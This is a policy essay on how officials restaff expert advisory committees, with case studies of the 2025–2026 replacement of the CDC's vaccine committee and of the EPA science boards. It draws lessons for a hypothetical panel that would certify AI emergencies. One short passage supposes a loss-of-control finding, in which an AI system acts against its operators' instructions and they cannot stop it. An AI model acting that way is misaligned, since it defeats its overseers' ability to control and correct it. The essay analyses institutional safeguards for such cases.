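# Political restaffing of expert advisory committees and the risk for panels that certify AI emergencies

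## What a certifying panel does and why officials want to control its membership

Governments often ask committees of outside experts to settle technical questions, such as which children should get a vaccine or how much of a pollutant harms health. The answer is often only advice, but sometimes a law attaches consequences to it, so the committee's vote changes what an insurer must pay for or what an official may do. A certifying panel is an expert body whose formal finding permits or requires others to act, and a legal trigger is the rule that gives the finding this effect.

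An official who appoints a panel's members can replace them if they seem likely to reach a finding the official dislikes. This is called restaffing, or reconstitution, and it can happen in a day or through several years of appointments. In 2025 the US health secretary replaced the whole committee that recommends vaccines, and administrations of both parties have remade the science boards of the Environmental Protection Agency. A panel that certifies emergencies caused by artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same risk.

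### How a finding acquires force

An expert panel's finding has legal force only if some other rule, usually a statute, specifies what follows from it. In the US, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 (FACA), now codified in the U.S. Code's *Federal Advisory Committees* (2022), limits advisory committees to advice and leaves decisions to the President or a federal officer, unless a statute or presidential directive specifically provides otherwise.

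The National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee only gives advice. Stuessy and Marchsteiner (2024) quote its statute in *The Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA)*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service. The statute requires a report to the President and several committees of Congress at least every three years, but nobody has to follow the recommendations. When a committee advises the President, FACA also requires the President or a delegate to send Congress, within a year of a public report, either proposals for action or reasons for inaction, which could fit on a page.

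An agency that must consider a panel's finding has less freedom to act alone, because skipping the panel can itself break the law. The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) recommends vaccine use to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). Judge Murphy of the federal district court in Massachusetts held in a preliminary ruling, *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), that the CDC must at least consider ACIP's recommendations before it adopts an immunization schedule. The government had argued that the agency could revise the schedule alone, under a general power to assist and advise the states. Murphy did not decide how far the CDC's director may depart from ACIP's advice after receiving it, so the duty is mostly procedural.

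ACIP also makes binding decisions. Under the Vaccines for Children program, the health secretary must buy pediatric vaccines for the states according to a list that ACIP establishes in a separate vote. The statute does not require an official to approve the list.

Many real triggers are partly automatic and partly discretionary. The Affordable Care Act obliges insurers to cover, at no cost to the patient, immunizations that "have in effect a recommendation" from ACIP. Under a federal regulation, a recommendation takes effect only when the CDC's director adopts it, which gives the director some discretion but leaves insurers none. Medicaid and veterans' benefits also refer to ACIP, and the schedule affects whether doctors have protection from lawsuits over vaccine injuries. The government's lawyers called the schedule non-binding and these effects "collateral". Murphy thought this ignored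 how the system works in practice, and it is hard to disagree when a recommendation can determine who pays for a vaccine.

ACIP dates from 1964. Congress later attached these consequences to its work, one statute at a time, while the health secretary kept choosing its members. A committee can thus gain considerable legal power under appointment rules suited to a body that only gives advice.

### The US rules for advisory committees

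FACA covers almost any committee, board, panel or task force that the President or an agency sets up or uses to get advice, if at least one member is from outside the federal government. Stuessy and Marchsteiner counted 1,021 such committees in fiscal year 2023. Statutes required 58% of them, and most of the others existed because an agency wanted or had permission to create them. The median committee had 16 members in an earlier count.

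The act does not specify how members are appointed. Under the regulations in the eCFR's *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), the agency head appoints them unless a statute or presidential directive gives the choice to someone else. Congress can set much more specific rules. The health secretary picks the members of the Advisory Commission on Childhood Vaccines, a separate body from ACIP, but Congress reserved three seats each for health professionals, the general public and attorneys. It also required one of the attorneys to have experience representing people with vaccine injuries and another to have experience representing manufacturers.

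A committee needs a charter on file before it may meet. The charter sets out its purpose, its duties, the official it reports to and the legal authority for any duty beyond advice. The committee expires after two years unless someone renews it or a statute sets a longer term. Its meetings are open to the public, with advance notice and minutes, and anyone may submit a written statement. A federal officer must call or approve each meeting and attend it.

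Two further requirements concern independence. Under the fair balance requirement, the membership must be "fairly balanced" in its members' viewpoints and in relation to the committee's work. The other requires provisions to ensure that neither the appointing authority (whoever chooses the members) nor any special interest inappropriately influences the advice.

These principles are good, but the means of enforcing them are weak. Congress wrote them first for its own committees, as instructions for drafting legislation, and extended them to the executive branch only "to the extent they are applicable", which the National Academies have pointed out the act never defines. The General Services Administration (GSA) oversees advisory committees across the government, but in 2008 GAO's *Federal Advisory Committee Act*, a review by Congress's audit office, reported that GSA had not issued the recommended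 guidance on balance because it had limited authority to make agencies comply. Judges have disagreed about whether courts can enforce fair balance. Smith (2008), in *Center for Policy Analysis v. Office U.S. Trade*, held that they could not for a group of trade committees, while Murphy allowed a fair-balance claim against the new ACIP to proceed.

In December 2025 the General Services Administration rewrote its regulations on advisory committees. *Federal Management Regulation* (2025) cites deregulation, simpler text and more accountability for how committees operate as the reasons. The new rules cut the minimum notice for a meeting from 15 days to seven. Agencies that set up committees at their own discretion used to submit a plan for balancing the membership; now they list their selection criteria in a broader written justification for the committee.

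Members normally leave when their terms end, when they resign or when the committee expires. Terms often match the two-year charter, and some committees stagger them so that a few experienced members always remain. But unless a statute, a presidential directive or the committee's founding document provides otherwise, members "serve at the pleasure of the appointing or inviting authority", which also has sole discretion over the length of their terms. By default, then, the official who must not improperly influence the committee's advice can dismiss its members at will. The 2025 rewrite kept this wording from the older text, the Code of Federal Regulations' *What policies apply to the appointment, and compensation or reimbursement of advisory committee members* (2024).

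### What certifying an AI emergency would involve

None of the statutes described above gives a panel the power to certify an AI emergency. Some advocates have asked for emergency mechanisms in general terms. In a Future of Life Institute submission to the White House, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan*, Van Beek (2025) urged intelligence agencies, the Pentagon, industry and civilian agencies to coordinate on "alert and emergency response mechanisms for AI threats". That request leaves open whether an official, an agency, or a panel of experts would decide that a threat justifies an alert. If it were a panel, its finding would allow the response to begin.

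A panel that certifies AI emergencies might have to find that a system has a dangerous capability, such as guiding an untrained person through building a weapon, although nobody has yet used it that way. It might have to find that an AI system caused an incident and that more harm is likely. Or it might have to find a loss of control, meaning that a system is acting against its operators' instructions and they cannot reliably stop it. Competent people could disagree in good faith about any of these findings. The capability finding is partly a forecast, the incident finding depends on identifying the cause, which can stay unclear for weeks, and the loss-of-control finding depends on how much remaining control the panel thinks is enough.

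Panel members would also have to voice any disagreement quickly. ACIP took the votes at issue before Murphy at meetings in June, September and December 2025. That schedule suits vaccine policy but would be useless for an AI system that is spreading between data centers. FACA allows less than seven days' notice of a meeting if the President cites national security or an agency head cites exceptional circumstances. Creating a new committee takes longer, since the agency must first justify it in writing, publish a notice and file a charter. A standing panel could therefore act sooner, but its members are known, and an official with months to spare can work out how they would vote. Assembling a panel during the crisis avoids that problem but creates a worse one, because the official already knows the case when picking the members.

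Much of the evidence would be secret, including a developer's internal logs, trade secrets and intelligence about foreign systems. FACA allows closed meetings if the President or agency head gives written reasons. It does not apply to committees of the Central Intelligence Agency, and the Director of National Intelligence can exempt that office's committees on national security grounds. The regulations also exclude committees whose work is "primarily operational", which includes making government decisions under a statute or presidential directive. A panel whose finding decides whether an emergency exists might well fall into that category. Giving the panel more power would therefore make its balance and openness depend less on FACA and more on its own founding statute.

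Secrecy also makes a panel's membership matter more to outsiders. When ACIP votes on published studies, a pediatrician can read the studies and decide that the committee got it wrong. But someone reading a one-paragraph finding about a classified incident has little to judge it by except the names of the people who signed it. Replacing those people would change the finding's credibility as well as its content, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the new members had corrected a bias or introduced one.

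### Pressure to deny and pressure to declare

Such a panel could face pressure either to certify an emergency or to deny one. The most obvious beneficiaries of a denial are the developer whose product a declared emergency would shut down, its investors, and the customers who have built their businesses on the product. An administration could also benefit if it had promised light regulation or feared losing ground to a foreign rival. So could an agency that had recently approved the system, or a military command that relied on it.

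Some people would benefit from a finding that an emergency exists. If the finding let the government halt a model, commandeer computing capacity or spend without the usual approvals, an official who wanted those powers for other reasons would want a panel willing to make it. Competitors of the affected company might welcome a freeze that spared their own systems. A politician facing public alarm might want to be seen acting, and to have experts share the blame if the shutdown proved needless.

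An official who replaces a panel may sincerely believe that industry has captured it or that its members exaggerate the danger of malfunctions, and may sometimes be right. FACA treats both the appointing authority and special interests as threats to independent advice. The official will usually claim to be removing a special interest, and critics will usually reply that the appointing authority is now influencing the panel. The dismissal letters would look much the same in either case, so motive is a poor test for telling good restaffing from bad.

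If the law treats a panel's silence as "no emergency", an official who wants that outcome only has to keep the panel from reaching a majority, while one who wants a declaration needs members who will vote for it.

### When replacement pays

The incentive fits in one line. Let V be what the preferred finding is worth to the official, compared with the finding they want to avoid. Let p be the chance that the present panel delivers it, q the chance that a new panel would, and C the cost of making the change. Replacement pays when

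V × (q − p) > C.

If the present panel has a 20% chance of delivering the finding an official prefers and a new panel would have a 70% chance, replacing the panel gives the official an expected gain of half of V, the value of that finding to the official. The official replaces the panel if that gain outweighs the trouble of doing so.

Legal force raises V in two ways. First, a finding that can stop a product or release emergency powers is worth more than a report that anyone can ignore. Second, legal force makes a panel's findings less dependent on persuasion. Advice works by persuading people, so an official who packs a purely advisory committee damages the credibility they wanted to use. If a statute requires the government to follow a panel's list, the list stays binding even when half the profession has stopped believing in the panel, at least until a court or the legislature steps in.

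Each seat matters more when the vote is close. If a 17-member panel leans 9 to 8 against an official, replacing one opponent with a supporter reverses the result, while a 14 to 3 panel would take six replacements. Officials who can fill only an occasional vacancy should therefore care most about closely divided panels. This is less true when they can replace everybody at once. The gap between q and p is then widest where the old panel was firmly opposed, so a lopsided majority gives officials a reason to replace the panel, even though it protects the panel against slow turnover.

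Ambiguous evidence affects restaffing differently from a close vote, because when the evidence is ambiguous an official can find qualified people who sincerely hold the preferred view. If the evidence is overwhelmingly against that view, credible candidates are scarce, and those who accept a seat may still vote against it, which lowers q.

The last term, C, covers lawsuits, bad press, lost time and the search for willing replacements. At-will removal keeps C low, and C barely rises with the number of members removed, since dismissing the whole panel takes hardly more paperwork than dismissing one member. According to Murphy, the health secretary dismissed all 17 members of ACIP on June 9, 2025, and began naming their successors on June 11. At that speed, an official could begin replacing an AI panel during the kind of emergency it would exist to certify. The panel might be slower to refill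 if its members needed security clearances, but an official who expected a conflict could line up cleared candidates in advance.

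## The replacement of the CDC vaccine committee, 2025 to 2026

Robert F. Kennedy Jr. took office as US health secretary on February 13, 2025. On May 27 he ordered the CDC to stop recommending COVID-19 vaccines to pregnant women and healthy children, without first consulting ACIP, the agency's vaccine advisory committee. On June 9 he dismissed all 17 of its members. He announced the first replacements on June 11, and the new committee began voting that month.

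### From a two-year search to a few months

Kennedy appointed more members on September 11, 2025. On January 13, 2026, he added two obstetricians, Adam Urato and Kimberly Biss, to the committee, which can have up to 19 voting members, according to Mahatole's *Health Secretary Kennedy appoints 2 new members to CDC's vaccine advisory panel*. He added two more physicians on February 27. One earlier appointee had left by then, so the committee had 15 members in March 2026.

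According to Murphy, choosing a member used to take about two years. The CDC emailed a call for candidates to the 30 medical and public health organizations with a formal liaison to ACIP, to current and past members, to professional associations and to academic centers. Applicants sent a curriculum vitae, a cover letter, letters of recommendation, and ethics and conflict-of-interest forms. A steering committee then reviewed the applications in depth. Anyone could also apply online at any time of year, and the agency published calls in the Federal Register, the government's daily journal. CDC's *Solicitation of Nominations for Appointment to the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (2024) appeared there on July 18, 2024. People who answered it could have expected a seat around mid-2026 on the usual schedule.

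Kennedy named new members two days after the dismissals, but he could have started looking for them earlier. The search must have taken less than four months, because he had not been in office longer than that. Murphy found that it involved "some limited outreach to candidates". The department published no call for nominations and ignored the online applications.

The members chosen in this search had different backgrounds from those the charter described. ACIP's charter asked for people who knew immunization practice, had used vaccines in clinical work, had done vaccine research, or could assess vaccines' safety and efficacy. Murphy compared the roster on the CDC's website with that list and thought that at most six of the 15 members had meaningful experience with vaccines. Those six included the two newest members, whom he assumed to be qualified because they joined after the plaintiffs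 filed their motion, so only four of the 13 he examined passed. The other nine included a psychiatrist, a pediatric cardiologist, an emergency physician and a transplant surgeon with more than 120 publications, and Murphy accepted that they were experts in their own fields. The government's lawyers answered that every member had an advanced degree and that the group covered a wide range of clinical and research work.

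### What an ACIP recommendation sets off

The statutes behind the four federal programs tied to ACIP each word the connection differently.

| Program | What the statute attaches to ACIP | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Insurers must cover, free to the patient, immunizations with an ACIP recommendation in effect | People with private insurance |
| Medicaid | Plans must provide approved vaccines that ACIP recommends | People on Medicaid |
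| Veterans' health benefits | Benefits follow the adult immunization schedule, defined as the one ACIP establishes | Veterans |
| Vaccines for Children | The health secretary buys vaccines for the states from a list ACIP establishes | Children in low-income families |

Insurers may not have to cover a new vaccine until more than a year after ACIP recommends it. IBTimes UK's *Americans Could Face Years of Paying Out of Pocket for New Vaccines* (2026) gives the example of an insurance plan that runs by the calendar year. The plan might not have to cover a vaccine recommended in December 2026 until January 2028, and a recommendation one month later could delay that date to January 2029. COVID-19 vaccines are an exception, because Congress gave insurers only 15 days after a recommendation to start covering them.

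Some state laws also bar pharmacists from giving vaccines that ACIP has not recommended, according to UA.News' *US vaccine recommendations stalled after ACIP changes blocked*, which summarizes a Guardian report. States that ignore the CDC's schedule can lose federal money.

The CDC schedule also affects doctors' liability. A 1986 federal law set up a no-fault compensation program for vaccine injuries, which covers a vaccine only if the CDC recommends it for routine use in children or pregnant women and a federal excise tax applies to it. In August 2025 the American Academy of Pediatrics published its own schedule. Kennedy responded on social media that the law would not protect doctors whose recommendations departed from the CDC's official list. He was using the official schedule's legal effect to discourage doctors from following a rival one. Murphy did not decide how much protection a doctor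 loses when a vaccine stays on the schedule but moves out of the routine category.

### The three votes of 2025

Two of the new committee's three contested votes moved a vaccine from one category of recommendation to another. The *Request for Information* (2026) from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) defines the categories. Under a routine recommendation, doctors vaccinate everyone in an age group unless there is a medical reason not to. Under a risk-based recommendation, the default is also to vaccinate, but only people with particular risk factors are covered. Under shared clinical decision-making, also called individual-based decision-making, there is no default, and the doctor and the patient or parent decide together.

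In its first vote, in June 2025, the committee passed three recommendations that manufacturers stop using thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some flu vaccines, in shots for children, pregnant people and adults. In September it moved COVID-19 vaccines for adults and children from routine to shared decision-making. The CDC had already made that change for healthy children in the spring, on Kennedy's order and without the old committee, so the new committee was partly approving what he had already done.

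In December the committee voted 8 to 3 to recommend that parents decide individually whether to give the hepatitis B vaccine, including the birth dose, to a baby whose mother has tested negative for the virus. The three votes against suggest that the new members did not vote as a bloc, although three of the eight in favor would have had to switch sides to change the result. This vote and the other two all changed existing ACIP recommendations, and the CDC put all three changes into its schedules.

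ACIP had a standard method for evaluating evidence before it voted. It considered how common and serious a disease was, how safe and effective the vaccine was, how good the studies were, what vaccination would cost and how practical it would be. Members used the Evidence to Recommendations framework to weigh these factors and to show publicly how they had weighed them.

ACIP used the framework when it considered extending the human papillomavirus (HPV) vaccine to adults aged 27 to 45. It found uncertainty about how large the public health problem was in that age group and whether people would accept the vaccine. The benefit varied a lot from person to person, and a routine recommendation would have been expensive, so ACIP chose shared decision-making. Before 2025, the CDC had put only four vaccines in this category, each time after using the framework and only for specific ages and risks.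 The September vote on COVID-19 vaccines, by contrast, covered adults and children generally.

It is less certain how much of the method the new committee skipped. The medical societies that sued Kennedy alleged that his May order on COVID-19 vaccines bypassed the framework, and that the CDC never published the reasons and the guidance for doctors that had come with the four earlier designations. They also alleged that members and invited speakers made inaccurate or misleading claims before each of the three votes. Murphy didn't rule on these allegations. He suspended the votes because the committee that took them had probably been formed unlawfully, and he didn't decide whether the evidence supported them.

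ACIP does much of its work in smaller groups that study the research and draft the wording for the full committee to vote on. Members of the liaison organizations used to sit in these groups and help review the clinical evidence. No one disputes that Kennedy had removed them by August 1, 2025, on the ground that their organizations were "special interest groups". The committee therefore voted on COVID-19 and hepatitis B vaccines without these reviewers.

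### Conflicts of interest

Kennedy said he had to dismiss the old members to restore public trust and reduce conflicts of interest, according to Fox News' *RFK Jr reshapes CDC vaccine panel with new OB-GYN appointments* (2026). The Defender's *HHS Seeks New Vaccine Advisers as Lawsuit Challenging Previous Panel Members Drags On* put the accusation more pointedly, as "financial ties to Big Pharma", but gave no payment figure for any of the 17 people. The Defender belongs to Children's Health Defense, which is appealing Murphy's ruling.

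To support the accusation of conflicts of interest, someone would have to show which companies paid each member, how much and for what, and whether the member then voted on one of those companies' products. A consulting fee from a vaccine maker is a serious problem if the member votes on its vaccine, and a much smaller one if the member steps aside. The government was well placed to make this case, because applicants had filled in conflict forms before they were appointed. If the forms or later payments had shown that some members were compromised, that would have been a good reason to dismiss those members. Kennedy would have needed such evidence about all 17 members to justify dismissing the whole committee on this ground.

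A better version of the argument has little to do with money. Rick Jaffe, the lawyer for Children's Health Defense, told The Defender that ACIP had long been a "captured committee" of scientists who thought only about adding more vaccines. Payment records could not prove or disprove that. The old selection process lends the complaint some support, because the CDC sent its call for candidates to past and current members and to organizations that already worked with the committee. A group that recruits largely through its own contacts can end up with a narrow range of opinion even if none of its members take money from industry.

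But if that was the problem, Kennedy could have used a public call for nominations or the open online application, both of which would have reached people outside the usual network. He used neither. A worry about conflicts would also be a reason to screen the new members more thoroughly than the old ones, which is hard to do in under four months. His stated reason may have been sincere, and it could explain why he wanted to remove the old members, but it doesn't explain how he chose the new ones.

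The new members and their supporters defend the committee's work. Retsef Levi, a professor of operations management at MIT who led the committee's group on COVID-19 vaccines, told The Defender that members had done their best to "follow the science". He said they had tried to build a culture of debate about vaccine safety while medical organizations treated them with constant "hostility and adversity". He called Murphy's ruling "highly politicized" and said he was puzzled that a judge felt able to assess the members' qualifications.

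Levi has a point about judges and science, because a court is poorly equipped to decide whether an epidemiologist who studies tuberculosis understands vaccines well enough. But a court can much more easily see that a charter calls for vaccine expertise and that a psychiatrist's official biography mentions none, and most of Murphy's examples were of that kind.

Jim O'Neill, then acting director of the CDC, said the members appointed in January had the clinical expertise to make decisions "driven by evidence, not dogma". One of them, Urato, had argued that the CDC assured pregnant women that COVID-19 vaccines were safe before it had enough data. Supporters thought he would bring scrutiny that the old committee lacked, while critics feared he would weaken confidence in vaccines. Officials would appoint someone like Urato whether they wanted more debate or a particular result.

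### Eleven months without a meeting

The new committee last met in December 2025. The government moved its next meeting from late February to March 18 and 19 and announced the new dates in CDC's *Meeting of the Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices* (2026). On March 16, Murphy suspended the appointments of 13 members while the lawsuit continues. He also suspended every vote the new committee had taken and a reduced childhood vaccine schedule that the CDC had issued in January without consulting ACIP. Only the two members appointed in February remained, and the March meeting could not go ahead.

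The CDC announced in April 2026 that it had renewed ACIP's charter, but the renewal contained an administrative error and the old charter lapsed. In May, CDC's *Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP); Notice of Charter Re-Establishment* (2026) withdrew the announcement and re-established the committee.

Health officials had used the April charter renewal to widen the list of relevant expertise, which according to The Defender now included toxicology, biostatistics, nursing and consumer issues. Jaffe welcomed the change because it "broadens the universe of qualified candidates considerably". It would also make people like the suspended members easier to defend in court, since Murphy had judged them against the narrower list. CIDRAP's *New ACIP charter could allow RFK Jr. to further restrict vaccine access* reported critics' warnings that the charter could help Kennedy further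 restrict access to vaccines.

The government had cancelled three meetings by mid-November 2026, and the next was due on February 24 to 26, 2027, according to *Health Officials Miss Childhood Vaccine Safety Report Deadline* by Jaxen, a Substack writer sympathetic to the administration's vaccine agenda. Jaxen adds that the government has appealed only the stay of the 13 appointments. The appeal judges heard arguments in October, and one doubted the legal authority for Murphy's order, but they had not issued a decision by mid-November.

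Murphy did not bar Kennedy from appointing a new committee. He said that choosing one was the department's job and declined to assume that it couldn't form a lawful one. Experts told the Guardian that Kennedy could appoint a new committee but had not done so. The department's deputy general counsel, Matthew Zorn, told the appeals court that Kennedy wanted ACIP back at work but expected any new committee to be "right back in court".

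That fear is reasonable because the medical societies have repeatedly widened their lawsuit, but it is a weak reason for waiting more than seven months to ask for candidates. Murphy had objected to a rushed and closed search, so a slower, open search would have been the obvious way to address his objection.

The CDC called for candidates on October 30, 2026, with nominations due by December 31. It asked for a "balanced range of scientific, clinical, and public health expertise", including people who know about consumers' views or the social side of immunization programs. It left unclear whether the suspended members would return, and whether new people would fill all the seats or only some. Demasi (2026), in *Kennedy moves to rebuild ACIP*, found that the suspended members did not know either. Richard Hughes, a former Moderna vice president who represents the pediatricians' academy in the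 lawsuit, read the call as a sign that Kennedy wanted a committee that would continue the last one's work.

The February meeting is 55 days after the nomination deadline, but selecting members used to take two years. Unless the appeal court restores the suspended members, the department will have to choose new ones quickly again, meet with very few people, or postpone the meeting.

The lack of new recommendations is already costing patients money. In August 2026 the Food and Drug Administration approved a new flu vaccine from Moderna for people aged 50 and over. Ron Kroening, a 63-year-old with asthma, got it on his doctor's advice and paid $40 because his insurer did not cover a vaccine without an ACIP recommendation. Insurers may cover it voluntarily, but a recommendation at the February meeting would probably come too late to require coverage before January 2029, because the meeting falls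 after the end of the year. The stay also suspended some of the new committee's decisions in favor of vaccines, including one from September 2025 on preventing respiratory syncytial virus, though insurers seem to be covering those products anyway.

The inactivity also has political effects. With the old recommendations back in force and no panel to make new ones, the schedule is more or less frozen. That might suit people who liked the schedule as it stood in early 2025, but not those waiting for a new vaccine. People may not trust the committee even if it starts working again. Dorit Reiss, a vaccine expert quoted in the Guardian's report, said that confidence in ACIP's independence had suffered badly and that the committee might never work as it used to without major changes.

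### Speed, and how much the new members mattered

After the two-day changeover, the new committee held all three contested votes within about six months. The court issued its stay 280 days after the dismissals and 131 days after the medical societies first challenged the committee's makeup, on November 5. The societies are therefore partly responsible for the delay. The lawsuit suspended every vote, but a ruling four months after a challenge would be of little use if a restaffed AI panel had denied an emergency and the harm had already followed.

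Reversing the replacement has been much slower. Seven and a half months passed between the stay and the call for nominations, and nobody knows when ACIP will next have enough members to meet.

The new members' effect on the outcome is harder to judge. Kennedy altered the COVID-19 recommendations in May 2025, while the old committee was still in place. In January 2026 the CDC cut the number of routine childhood vaccines from 17 to 11 without a vote from the new committee. Kennedy might therefore have got most of what he wanted whoever sat on ACIP, at least until a court stopped him. We also don't know how the 17 dismissed members would have voted on thimerosal or hepatitis B if they had stayed.

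The best evidence that the members did matter comes from the Vaccines for Children program. After the January cuts, the government still needed ACIP's vote to match the program's list to the new schedule. Robert Malone, the committee's vice chair, said openly that it would vote at its next meeting, but Murphy's stay prevented this. The vote would have shown new members delivering something that the Secretary could not lawfully order on his own. The votes that did take place can't show this, because a determined Secretary had chosen the members, changed how they reviewed the evidence and already acted on one of the questions himself.

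## Eligibility rules, non-renewal and resets at the EPA's science boards

Kennedy replaced ACIP in one step, but an official can also change a panel gradually, through steps that each look routine. In 2002 the CDC's advisory committee on childhood lead poisoning was preparing to consider whether the agency should lower the blood-lead level it treated as a cause for concern. Tommy Thompson, then health secretary, refused one member another term and turned down other researchers whom CDC staff had proposed. His own choices included William Banner, who had given expert evidence for a paint manufacturer in a lawsuit over lead. Thompson dismissed nobody, and choosing members was part of his job. The CDC kept the old level until 2012, though it might have done the same if the rejected candidates had been on the committee.

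The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) began remaking its science boards in similar small steps in 2017, then dismissed two of them outright in 2021 and again in 2025. The larger, the Science Advisory Board, has about 40 members and advises on the science behind the agency's rules. The Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee (CASAC) has seven and reviews the national limits on six common pollutants, including soot and ozone. By law, CASAC's members must include a physician, a member of the National Academy of Sciences and someone from a state air pollution agency.

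CASAC only gives advice, but judges pay attention to it. A lawyer who later wrote Foley Hoag's *EPA Again Reconstitutes The SAB And CASAC* (2026) called agreement with CASAC "both a necessary and sufficient condition to surviving judicial review" of an air rule. Even if that is an exaggeration, an Administrator who wants a limit to hold up in court has a strong reason to want CASAC's support.

### The grant rule and the end of automatic second terms

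Scott Pruitt took over the EPA in February 2017. That May he told nine of the 18 members of the Board of Scientific Counselors, which reviews the agency's research programs, that he would not renew their terms (EHS Daily Advisor, 2017). Some of this turnover was unavoidable because five members had already served six years and could not continue.

On October 31 Pruitt barred anyone who held an EPA research grant from the agency's advisory committees. EPA's *Administrator Pruitt Issues Directive to Ensure Independence, Geographic Diversity & Integrity* (2017) presented this as a way to make advisers financially independent of the agency. By the EPA's count, members of its three main science boards had received more than $77 million in agency grants over three years while serving. The directive also called for regular rotation and for more members from state, tribal and local governments and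 from neglected regions. These aims are all reasonable, but together they gave Pruitt a reason to replace almost any long-serving university scientist. He announced the same day that he would appoint new leaders and members to all three boards.

The worry about grants has some basis, since a scientist whose laboratory depends on EPA money might hesitate to tell the agency that its work is poor. But Pruitt exempted state, tribal and local agencies, which can depend on the same money, and the directive did not similarly bar people who consulted for industry. In a statement quoted by the American Institute of Physics (AIP), Chris McEntee, who ran the American Geophysical Union, rejected the idea that federal grants compromise a scientist's objectivity. Even Michael Honeycutt, whom Pruitt made chairman of the Science Advisory Board, later said it was wrong to exclude scientists with EPA funding.

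An eligibility rule could reshape an AI panel just as easily. Most people with direct experience of the most advanced systems have taken money from a developer, a government or a charity concerned with AI risk. Whoever decides which of these funders disqualifies a candidate largely decides which opinions the panel will contain.

Pruitt also ended the EPA's custom of automatically reappointing board members for a second three-year term, according to Reilly (2021), in *Decks cleared*. Those who lost CASAC seats included Donna Kenski, a data scientist whom the Obama administration had appointed in 2016 over the objections of Senator Jim Inhofe, an ally of Pruitt's. Pruitt's successor, Andrew Wheeler, still gave second terms to CASAC's chairman, the risk consultant Tony Cox, and to James Boylan, a state air official from Georgia (EPA, 2020). Without the custom, the Administrator could decide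 case by case whom to keep.

The EPA dropped the grant ban in 2020 after losing in court, but the people it had appointed under the ban kept their seats.

### Departures and arrivals

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit office, reviewed the appointments at the request of a group of mostly Democratic senators. Its report, *EPA Advisory Committees* (2019), describes the agency's normal procedure. Staff first collect nominations; one chemicals committee had about 100 nominees for 18 seats. They then write a "membership grid", a short list that names at least one preferred candidate and one alternate for each point of view the committee needs, and explains their choices. The Administrator makes the final choice, but the grid records in writing what the staff advised.

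For 20 appointments to the Science Advisory Board and CASAC in fiscal year 2018, staff did not prepare grids showing which candidates they preferred. Pruitt's managers instead asked for briefings and chose from the full list of nominees. The EPA told GAO that the briefings were more rigorous than a grid and that the public had more chances to comment on candidates. That may be true, but GAO found no briefing documents in the appointment files, and the EPA did not supply any with its reply. The grids would have been the easiest place to see whether an Administrator had passed over the staff's preferred candidates for political reasons.

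GAO also found that no ethics official had certified 17 of the 74 financial disclosure forms it checked. The federal ethics office had already found similar gaps in the EPA's files from 2015.

GAO checked whether membership had changed more than usual by comparing each board's members just before a presidential term began with its members about 15 months later.

| Start of term | Academics on the Science Advisory Board | Academics on the Board of Scientific Counselors |
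|---|---|---|
| January 2009 | 83% before, 82% after | 55% before, 56% after |
| January 2013 | 82% before, 73% after | 58% before, 56% after |
| January 2017 | 77% before, 50% after | 65% before, 20% after |

Turnover at the Science Advisory Board was much less striking. In the 15 months after January 2017, 45% of its members left, compared with 35% after January 2009, and GAO did not count the difference as notable. The bigger change was in who filled the vacant seats. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group critical of Pruitt, calculated that industry's share of the board rose from 6% to 23% between 2017 and 2018.

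The change was also selective. GAO found no notable shift at 14 of the 18 committees it examined.

The EPA did not deny cutting the academics' share on purpose. It said that 77% was too much for one "stakeholder group" and that federal law requires balance. But the law requires a balance of viewpoints and of the functions a committee performs, and working at a university isn't a viewpoint. Two toxicologists from different universities may disagree more about a chemical than either does with a toxicologist from a state agency. The Environmental Protection Network, a group of former EPA staff, and its allies make a related point in *EPN, UCS, and former chartered CASAC Members' Comments for the Public Meeting* (2026), that CASAC's members are there to give expert opinion, not to represent interest groups.

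GAO recommended that the EPA prepare grids for every committee. The EPA refused at first, but in its August 2021 handbook it tells staff to include them, and GAO now lists the recommendation as implemented. The Administrator can still choose other people, but there should now be a record when that happens.

### A small committee without its specialists

CASAC's seven members are too few to cover toxicology, epidemiology, atmospheric chemistry and medicine for six pollutants, so for decades the EPA appointed a panel of specialists to advise it on each pollutant under review. In October 2018 the agency disbanded the panel for particulate matter, or soot, and dropped its plans for one on ozone. The former members of the soot panel later met on their own.

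CASAC still had all seven seats, so the legal requirements looked unchanged. But when Cox wrote to Wheeler in April 2019, the committee had concluded, according to the Environmental Protection Network, that it lacked the expertise to judge whether the standards were adequate. It still went on to advise on the standards.

An official who abolishes a supporting panel instead of replacing the main one doesn't have to find new members or defend their qualifications. Abolishing it also leaves the main panel with fewer experts to correct its members.

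### The 2021 dismissals

Michael Regan became Administrator under President Biden in March 2021. On March 31 he dismissed all 49 members of the Science Advisory Board and CASAC, some of them years before their terms ended. EPA (2021) called this a "reset" and gave three reasons: the grant ban had kept qualified academics out, the agency had abolished the specialist panels, and, as GAO had found, it had skipped the normal appointment process.

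These three faults were real, and an independent GAO audit had documented one of them. Regan did not need to dismiss anybody to fix the other two, because the grant ban had already ended and he could have appointed new specialist panels to work with the existing committee. GAO criticized 20 appointments, but he dismissed 49 people.

His better argument was that waiting for terms to expire would take too long. Cox and Boylan had begun new three-year terms in October 2020, so Regan would have had to wait until autumn 2023 to fill those seats. Meanwhile the EPA was reconsidering a soot rule that rested partly on the committee's advice. If everyone must respect the terms of members appointed through a flawed process, the administration that appointed them benefits from the flaws. But if a new Administrator may cut terms short whenever the last appointments look improper, the terms protect nobody,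 because those appointments will often look improper to a new Administrator.

Republicans accused Regan of doing what he had condemned. Members of the House Oversight Committee (2021) called the decision "unprecedented", and Morrisey (2021), then West Virginia's attorney general, told him that such a wholesale change threatened to politicize the boards' work. Both had partisan reasons to object, but some scientists who agreed with them are harder to dismiss. Robert Mace, who had served on the Science Advisory Board under Obama and Trump, said in *Regan's contentious bid to reset EPA scientific integrity* (Bogardus, 2021) that the message seemed to be that "each administration gets its own science". Honeycutt, who had left the board in 2020, thought Pruitt and Wheeler had been wrong about the grants and Regan wrong about the firings. Regan replied that he had consulted career staff before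 acting, that the decision was "not politically motivated at all" and that anyone he had dismissed could apply again.

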